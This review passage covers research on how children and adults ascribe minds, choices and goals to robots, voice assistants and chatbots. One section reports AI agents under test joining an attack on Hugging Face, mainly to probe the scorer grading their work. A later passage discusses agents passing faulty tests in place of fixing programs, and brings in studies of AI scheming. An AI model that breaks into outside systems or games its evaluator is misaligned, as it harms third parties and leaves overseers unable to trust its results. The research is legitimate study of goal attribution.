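The experiment shows that children take account of who is controlling a robot when they judge its mental abilities. It leaves open whether they do so when they judge its goals, because the puppet didn't ask whether Sparky wanted to hit the ball. A child could decide that a remote-controlled robot can't see and still think that it is going for the red ball.

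### Whether a robot could do otherwise

A robot follows a program, so its actions are more clearly constrained than a person's. Flanagan, Rottman and Howard used this difference to study how children think about choice. In *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, they found that five- to seven-year-olds attributed the ability to choose about equally to a humanoid robot and a human child.

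*The minds of machines* (Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, 2023) summarises a 2021 study by the same researchers, in which children were uncertain whether a robot could freely change its behavior to avoid harming a person. The children may have thought that robots don't care about harm, or that robots can't think through reasons for acting.

"Choice" has a different meaning here than in the infant experiments, where an agent chose just by going to one of two objects. A child who says that a robot could have done otherwise is judging whether it was free. A child could deny that the robot was free and still expect it to keep going for the same ball.

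### What children say about a smart speaker

A chapter of Xu (2020), *Learning with Conversational Agents*, describes a study in which 28 children aged three to six spent about 40 minutes with a Google Home Mini. The chapter is a version of a paper that Xu and Mark Warschauer published the same year. The speaker asked the children about themselves, read them a story with questions, and then let them ask whatever they liked. When the researchers asked the children what they had been talking to, 16 described a device, five described a human, and seven described something else, such as "a sound we can't see".

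| What children said the speaker could do or be | Children who agreed, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Be smart | 26 |
| Talk | 26 |
| Listen | 25 |
| Remember the conversation | 24 |
| Feel emotion | 19 |
| Like others as a friend | 18 |
| See | 7 |

Few children thought that the speaker could see, so a habit of saying yes can't explain their other answers. The children's reasons also suggest that many of them meant what they said. One child explained that the speaker "talks with a magic mouth we can't see". A child speaking figuratively wouldn't need to explain how something without a mouth can talk, though a child absorbed in a game might still make up an explanation.

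The conversation itself may have produced some of these beliefs. If a child said her favorite color was blue, the speaker replied that blue was its favorite too, so children had just heard it say it had a favorite. Xu's team had also programmed it to give a general reply when the software did not recognise what a child said. One child thought it was smart "because it always talks back to me", but some of its replies were these general ones.

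Recordings of children's behavior are also hard to interpret. In another of Xu's studies, a smart speaker read to children and asked them questions. The children tended to communicate non-verbally as well as in speech, although the speaker could detect only sound. They might have thought it could see them, or they might have carried over a habit from talking to people, much as adults gesture on the telephone.

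### Talking without moving, and moving without talking

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir compared the Alexa voice assistant, which talks, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which moves, and the humanoid robot Nao, which does both. They interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 after showing them a roughly 20-second video of each. In the videos, Alexa answered a man's questions, Roomba turned when it met furniture and walls, and Nao gestured while reciting lines from a film.

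The table gives average ratings across all ages, followed by the share of children who thought each machine could have chosen to act differently. The researchers asked about a physical injury only for the two machines that move, and about making someone cry only for the two that talk.

| Question | Alexa | Roomba | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental abilities, such as thinking (0 to 3) | 1.06 | 0.66 | 1.19 |
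| More like a computer (0) or a person (5) | 1.07 | 0.95 | 2.08 |
| Could choose not to do a harmless programmed task | 58% | 57% | 54% |
| Could choose not to hurt someone's toe | Not asked | 74% | 82% |
| Could choose not to make someone cry | 79% | Not asked | 84% |

Children credited Alexa with about as much mental ability as Nao, and both with more than Roomba. Evidently children will say that a machine thinks even if it doesn't move or have a body like a person's. They also placed all three closer to a computer than to a person, so they weren't mistaking the machines for people. They rated Nao higher than the other two for physical and emotional experiences such as pain and fear.

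Roomba's low rating may not conflict with the infant experiments, in which things that moved by themselves and adjusted to obstacles were good candidates for having goals. The rating covered thinking and knowing good from bad, and a child could believe that Roomba is trying to get round the bed without believing that it knows right from wrong. Nobody asked the children what Roomba was trying to do. The three machines also differed in familiarity, as well as in speech and movement. About 82 percent of the children knew Alexa, 69 percent knew Roomba and only 11 percent knew Nao.

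The researchers also asked children whether a machine could have chosen to act differently. For example, they told children that someone had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and that it was now cleaning the bedroom. The kind of machine made little difference, and children were no more likely to think Nao could have chosen otherwise than Roomba or Alexa could.

Children were more willing to say that a machine could have avoided causing harm. In those stories the machine was doing its usual job when somebody got hurt, so children may have thought that its program didn't require the injury. Or they may have been thinking about what should have happened. Children who gave this answer also tended to credit the machine with more mental abilities, which suggests that they meant what they said. But the correlations were weak, and Flanagan and colleagues found none for the harmless tasks.

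### How answers change with age and use

Older children were less likely to think that a machine could depart from its program. For the harmless tasks, the odds of saying that it could choose fell by about 37 percent with each year of age. If 80 percent of five-year-olds gave this answer (an invented figure), their odds would be 4 to 1. At the same rate of decline, the odds for ten-year-olds would be about 0.39 to 1, or 28 percent.

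Over the same ages, children became more likely to say that the machine did its harmless task "on purpose", with the odds rising by about 61 percent a year. Older children also thought that the machine had no choice, so they may not have meant that it intended to do the task. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children may take the phrase to mean "by design". A researcher who asked only this question might have concluded that children see machines as more intentional as they get older.

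Other studies also found that older children see machines as less like living things. All the six-year-olds in Xu's study described the speaker as a technological object, while younger children gave mixed answers. In another experiment Xu describes, children watched a robot solve a maze, and a third of those aged four to seven credited the robot's own ability, but none of those aged eight to ten did. Young children's readiness to say yes may explain some of the trend, but probably not all of it, because the questions about choice offered two alternatives.

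Experience with machines could explain the change, because children who use them more also see them fail more often. A six-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that Alexa couldn't get upset, because when she tried it, Alexa said it wasn't sure about that. A seven-year-old said of Roomba that "basically it has to move no matter what". But the researchers found no reliable effect of experience once they took age into account. They counted only how many kinds of device each child had used, not how often or for what, so they could easily have missed an effect.

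A first meeting with a robot may have the opposite effect. In *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot* (2021), five-year-olds attributed more perceptual abilities to a robot after interacting with it than before, but still no biological ones. A short session with a new robot therefore doesn't reliably show what children will think after living with one.

### Generative chatbots

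Much of what children learned about older voice assistants depended on what those devices could do. *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (2017) studied 26 participants aged 3 to 10 as they used Alexa, Google Home, a small robot and a chatbot. *Alexa, what are you?* used focus groups with 27 children aged 6 to 10. These studies are now partly historical, because a child today may talk to a chatbot that can hold a long conversation on almost any subject, and will less often hear that it doesn't understand.

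Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, studied 23 children aged five and six, only two of whom had used a chatbot before. The children made up stories with a parent and with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on the language model GPT-4, in either order, and then with both together. The researchers then asked them the same questions about Fluffo and the parent, five on each kind of ability.

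| Ability | Fluffo, average out of 5 | Parent, average out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling emotions | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Children rated Fluffo lower than their parents on every measure, but still high. The researchers gave Fluffo an expressive face and described it as a character living in the nearby mountains, which may partly explain the ratings. The study didn't compare Fluffo with a plainer chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the face and the story.

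The questionnaire also asked about wanting and preferring, the abilities closest to having goals. Twelve of the 23 children had missing data for these questions, so the researchers left the questions out of the analysis. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether children thought Fluffo wanted anything.

Children exchanged turns with Fluffo less than a quarter as often as with a parent, and those who rated it as more human-like didn't reliably exchange more turns with it. The recorded talk therefore didn't clarify what the ratings meant. The researchers also measured blood flow in a part of the brain that is active when people think about other minds. In the session with Fluffo alone, children who gave Fluffo higher ratings for perception had more activity there (r = .68). They might have been thinking about what Fluffo could see or know, but the analysis included no more than 18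 children.

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) systematically reviews what leads children to see generative chatbots as human-like and what effects this has. AI toys complicate the comparison because they put a chatbot inside something that children already pretend is alive. Only one child in Kim's study used a smart toy, so the results are weak evidence of how children who own one would think of it.

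### Why these studies do not test motor experience

Children's answers about a voice assistant can't test the motor simulation version of the own-experience account, because the device makes no bodily movement for a child to match. It speaks, as children do, but its speech is not an action directed at an object, and none of these researchers compared children who differed in speaking experience.

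Roomba and Sparky move, but the children who watched them had been reaching and walking for years. To test the role of motor experience, researchers would have to give some children practice that others lacked, as in the sticky mittens studies. The age trend can't replace such a test, because as children grow older and become less willing to credit machines with minds, they gain both motor skill and knowledge about machines.

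A looser version of the account doesn't require a matching movement. A child might imagine what she would think or feel in the speaker's place, much as Harris thinks children do in pretend play. The interviews don't rule this out, but the children in Xu's study gave other reasons for their answers. They often cited what the speaker had done, such as repeating their words, and seldom compared it with a person or another device. Those reasons fit accounts based on agency cues better, though children may not know how they reached their answers.

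## What the infant findings predict about the goals people ascribe to AI systems

Many AI systems give people less to look at than a claw or a box does. A chatbot has no body, and a software agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) may work for hours with nobody watching. The accounts of how infants read goals still make predictions about the goals people ascribe to such systems, if adults read goals in much the same way.

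### Predictions for four systems

Four AI systems serve as examples here: a humanoid robot that hands people tools, an industrial arm that sorts parts with a gripper, a text chatbot, and a software agent that works overnight to repair a faulty program.

On a strict own-experience account, in which people read goals through motor simulation, an observer can match the humanoid's reach to her own if the robot moves like a person. The industrial arm may bend where no human arm does, so the match is poor, and the other two systems don't move. Gerson and Woodward's version is less strict because it allows for analogy. Someone who has often repaired programs could see a similarity between her own work and a record of what the software agent did. If so, programmers should ascribe goals to it more readily than other people do.

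The teleological account predicts that people will ascribe goals to the arm as readily as to the humanoid if both get around obstacles efficiently and vary their routes. An arm that repeats one movement all day is like the box with a fixed route, so people should be less likely to see a goal in its movement. A single answer from a chatbot gives little evidence of a goal, but if the chatbot kept finding new ways to bring up a paid subscription whenever the user changed the subject, people should see selling the subscription as its goal. They should see no goal in the software agent's work while the work is hidden, but a clear one if they read that the agent tried a second method when the first failed.

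On the agent-detection account, a robot arm shows that it controls its own actions if it adjusts to a misplaced part without an operator. A chatbot answers people, as the green oval did by beeping, but infants could tell what the oval's goal was only after it had approached a toy. People should therefore readily treat a chatbot as an agent, but ascribe a particular goal to it only after it has made a choice.

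Associative accounts predict an expectation about what usually happens, which need not involve a goal.

| System | Strict own-experience account | Teleological account | Agent-detection account | Associative accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | Strong attribution if it moves like a person | Strong if it reaches an outcome efficiently and by varied means | Strong if it responds and makes choices; its shape may help | An expectation carried over from people's actions |
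| Industrial arm with a gripper | Weak | The same as for the humanoid, but weak if it only repeats one movement | Weak unless it adjusts to changes by itself | A firm expectation in anyone who has watched it work |
| Text chatbot | Weak or none | Weak from one answer; stronger if it keeps steering towards one outcome | An agent, but with no particular goal until it makes a choice | An expectation that it will answer |
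| Unseen software agent | Weak or none | None while its work is hidden; strong from a record of varied attempts | None while it is silent; stronger if it reports back or its record shows choices | An expectation based on how earlier tasks ended |

### Adults watching robots move

If people match the movements they see to their own, watching one movement should make it harder to perform a different one. Kilner and colleagues tested this in 2003, in *An interference effect of observed biological movement on action*. Adults moved an arm while watching a person or a robotic arm make the same movement or a different one. Their movements became more variable when they watched a person make a different movement, but the researchers found no evidence that this happened when they watched the robot do so.

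Later experiments also found interference with a humanoid robot. According to *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, the effect was smaller than with a person, and it disappeared when Chaminade and Cheng hid the robot's body under a cloth. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* says a humanoid and a person have similar effects. How the arm moves also seems to matter. *Atypical interference effect of action observation in autism spectrum conditions* reports more interference from movements that change speed as a human arm does than from those at constant speed, though it notes a counter-example. *Moving Just Like You* (Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues, 2012) concludes that interference depends on how similarly the agent and the observer can move.

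Motor simulation predicts this difference between the humanoid and the industrial arm. However, participants in these experiments typically watched an arm move back and forth without reaching for anything, so they had no object to identify as the arm's goal.

Studies of object-directed actions give a different result. In *The anthropomorphic brain*, Gazzola, Rizzolatti and colleagues (2007) compared brain responses to human and robotic actions. According to *Visual features of an observed agent* (2009), participants watched a person or an industrial robot on one day and performed the actions themselves on another. The mirror system responded similarly to the human and robotic hands. This fits Csibra's proposal that an observer who can't make a movement may use a movement of her own that has a similar effect.

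The robotic hand in that study differed from a human hand in both shape and movement. To separate the two, Cross, Liepelt and colleagues (2011), in *Robotic movement preferentially engages the action observation network*, scanned adults' brains as they watched a break-dancer move either naturally or in a rigid, robotic style. In a second experiment, participants also watched a Lego figure animated frame by frame to copy the dancer. The experiments were small, with 22 and 23 participants, but gave the same result. Brain areas that respond to other people's actions, including premotor areas, responded more strongly to the robotic style, whether the dancer or the Lego figure performed it.

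If a stronger response meant a better match, motor simulation would predict a weaker response to robotic movements, which participants in *Sensitivity to Differences in the Motor Origin of Drawings* rated as harder to reproduce. But a stronger response might indicate a mismatch. *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"* suggests that visual areas respond more to a robot's actions because they differ so much from human ones. This would not necessarily explain the response in premotor areas.

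Either way, researchers can't tell from the strength of these responses whether someone has identified a goal. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* describes an experiment in which adults judged an object's weight as accurately when a humanoid robot that moved like a person lifted it as when a person did. But someone can know how heavy an object is without knowing why the robot is lifting it.

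### What people say about robots and chatbots

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 studies and found that people tend to attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to other people. The own-experience account predicts this order, since a robot usually has more of a body for people to match to their own than a computer does. The agent-detection account can also explain it, if people have learned that things with human features are usually agents. But socially interactive behavior appears to alter the pattern, which is easier to explain if people respond to cues of agency.

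Chatbots are a harder test for the strict own-experience account. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. The ten related to intelligence, including planning, choosing and deciding, averaged 59, while the other ten, which included fear and hope, averaged 12.

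If people mean these answers literally, they attribute considerable mental ability to something with no body. But the researchers did not ask whether ChatGPT had goals. The average of 59 also includes answers about memory and communication, which people might attribute to a machine without thinking it was trying to do anything.

*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* uses "agency" to mean autonomous, intentional and goal-directed action. It reports that people generally see language models as having moderate agency, more than simple voice assistants but less than more autonomous AI systems. This supports the teleological and agent-detection accounts if people base their judgments on what the systems do.

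People may base the goals they ascribe to AI systems partly on what others tell them. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites evidence that people can come to see a mind in a machine after reading a simple description of it as autonomous or sentient. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that presentation has a similar influence. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), participants rated, among other things, how far an assistant called Corion could decide its own goals. This rating is closer to goal attribution than most of the measures in these studies. But Corion was imaginary, so participants could not see whether it pursued anything efficiently.

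### Working out what a group of software agents was after

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' reasons using about 1,300 records, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

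Other AI agents classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each could have several motives. The classification linked 97 to an interest in the automated scorer that would grade their work, 89 to finding a solution to their task or records of other attempts, and 21 to helping other agents. The analysis also assigned each agent one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for roughly 30 percent.

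The investigators had the same problem as an infant who has only seen a hand reach for a bear on the left and can't tell whether the goal is the bear or the location. The agents could have broken into Hugging Face's systems to find solutions or to learn about the scorer, so the attack alone did not show which purpose mattered more. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about the scorer, partly because many were already very confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. This is teleological reasoning, because it infers the goal from what the action could achieve, and searching for a solution is a poor way to get one if none exists.

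However, Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often had no clear plan for how the attack would help, beyond possibly finding something interesting. An observer who assumed that every action was an efficient means to a definite outcome would probably have ascribed too specific a goal to them.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. An attempt to get round this check would look pointless to someone who knew it didn't exist. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is a general problem. Observers can usually make a reasonable guess at what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer what it believes from its behavior, but they are often unsure of both with a language model.

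The earlier example of the jumping circle shows how much a mistaken belief can matter. A circle that was after the ball would jump with a probability of about 0.12 if it knew the way was clear, but would certainly jump if it wrongly believed that a wall was in the way. Suppose that the observer again starts with the ball and jumping for its own sake as equally probable goals. She knows there is no wall, but thinks there is a one in five chance that the circle has made this mistake (an invented figure):

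P(jump | ball) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 0.30

P(ball | jump) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 1) ≈ 0.23

An observer who was certain of the mistake would still think the two goals equally likely after seeing the jump, while one who ruled it out would get the earlier figure of 0.11. The written reasoning helped Wijk and colleagues with this problem because it contained evidence of what the agents believed.

The figures for the agents' motives are uncertain. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for their analysis, and found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

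The case shows that observers can ascribe fairly specific goals to software without seeing anything move, as the teleological account predicts. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because the observers were specialists whom OpenAI had allowed to investigate the agents' reasoning.

### From infants to adults

Like children's answers, adults' responses to machines can't test the role of early reaching, because adults have had decades of practice reaching. But these responses count against the claim that people can recognize a goal only if they can make a matching movement themselves.

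Chatbots also differ from the objects in infant experiments because they use language. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, argue that chatbots may lead people of all ages to see agency, because even infants treat a furry box as an agent after it has "conversed" in beeps. This is plausible, but infants could learn from the beeps only that the box replied. An adult also understands a chatbot's words, so if it produces "I want to help you", she can ascribe that goal to it before it has done anything to achieve it. No infant experiment with boxes or beeps tests how people respond to a statement like that.

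Adults also have beliefs about what kind of thing they are dealing with. Reinecke and colleagues describe an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in which people walked through a virtual forest and tried to detect other beings. There were none, but some participants believed they had a 95 percent chance of meeting one, and others a 5 percent chance. Those with the higher expectation reported more beings, and expectation affected the number reported more than whether mist made the forest hard to see.

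Knowing that something is a machine can have the opposite effect. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), people recognised irony in remarks attributed to an AI or a person. But when a remark didn't literally fit the situation, they were less likely to think the AI had meant it and more likely to think it had misunderstood. Two of their brain responses to the irony were also weaker when they thought it came from an AI. An infant watching a box has no comparable knowledge of machines that could make her less likely to ascribe a goal to it.

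The measures also differ, since researchers time how long infants look but usually ask adults for ratings. Thellman and colleagues found that self-reports sometimes conflict with evidence from behavior or the brain. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* cites work in which most indirect signs that people saw a mind in a robot did not match what those people said about the robot. Ratings are also hard to compare with one another. Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed self-report measures for humanoid robots, including 11 of the 501 papers they examined, and concluded that there was still no standard instrument.

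Adults, like children, may not mean their answers literally. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that few studies of human-robot interaction set out to test whether people believe robots really have minds. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review as finding that people ascribe goals even to systems they acknowledge have none, especially systems that use language and respond to them.

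### Which cues are good evidence of a goal

Whether people ascribe goals to an AI system is a separate question from whether they are right to. Much of the discussion starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if it is useful to describe AI systems this way, that is at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes many studies of AI "scheming" for describing models as having preferences and goals when the findings don't support it. A model can take on many roles depending on its instructions, so a goal it seems to have in one role may disappear in another.

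It is easier to establish that a system's behavior is goal-directed, meaning that it changes what it does in ways that bring about a particular outcome. A human appearance is almost no evidence of this, because a designer can add a face to a robot, or give a chatbot a friendly name, without changing how either behaves. Self-initiated activity is not much better evidence, because a backup program can start every night on a timer.

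Conversation is also weak evidence of a goal, though it strongly affects what people believe. The chatbot ELIZA held conversations in 1966 with far simpler technology than today's models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people attributed understanding and intentions to such programs because of fairly superficial features of their language. The paper also reports a disagreement about newer models. Montemayor argued that GPT-3 had no communicative intentions because it lacked communicative goals, while Attah replied that language models may have them in a weak sense that depends on having choices. Even if Attah is right, being able to choose other words does not show what outcome, if any, a model is working towards.

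Equifinal variation is much better evidence. If a software agent tries another method when the first one fails, and stops once it has succeeded, its behavior depends on the outcome in a way that a fixed sequence of actions does not. The designers could have programmed in a list of alternatives, so the agent's response to an obstacle they did not anticipate is more informative than its response to a familiar one. This evidence would still not show that the agent wants anything, or that it would pursue the same outcome after the user gave it a different task.

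Observers also have to separate outcomes that normally occur together. An agent that repairs a program until it passes its tests might be aiming for a working program or just a passing score. Researchers could distinguish the two by including a faulty test that a correct program would fail. If the agent makes the program incorrect in order to pass, the score better describes its goal. The faulty test would serve the same purpose as swapping the toys in Woodward's experiment.

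Researchers can also check whether ascribing a goal to a system helps people predict what it will do next. *Trilemma* (2026) says that observers who infer an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than they could without the goal, and that this usually held in its experiments. It offers this as a reason for describing agents in human terms, but makes no claim about their mental states. To show that the goal itself improves the forecast, researchers should also compare the goal-based forecast with one based only on what similar agents usually do.

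An agent's written reasoning can suggest which goal to test for, but it does not directly record that goal. *Trilemma* found that such reasoning helped predict what agents would do, but fluctuated so much that it was often hard to tell whether an agent held a particular belief at a given moment or had acted intentionally.
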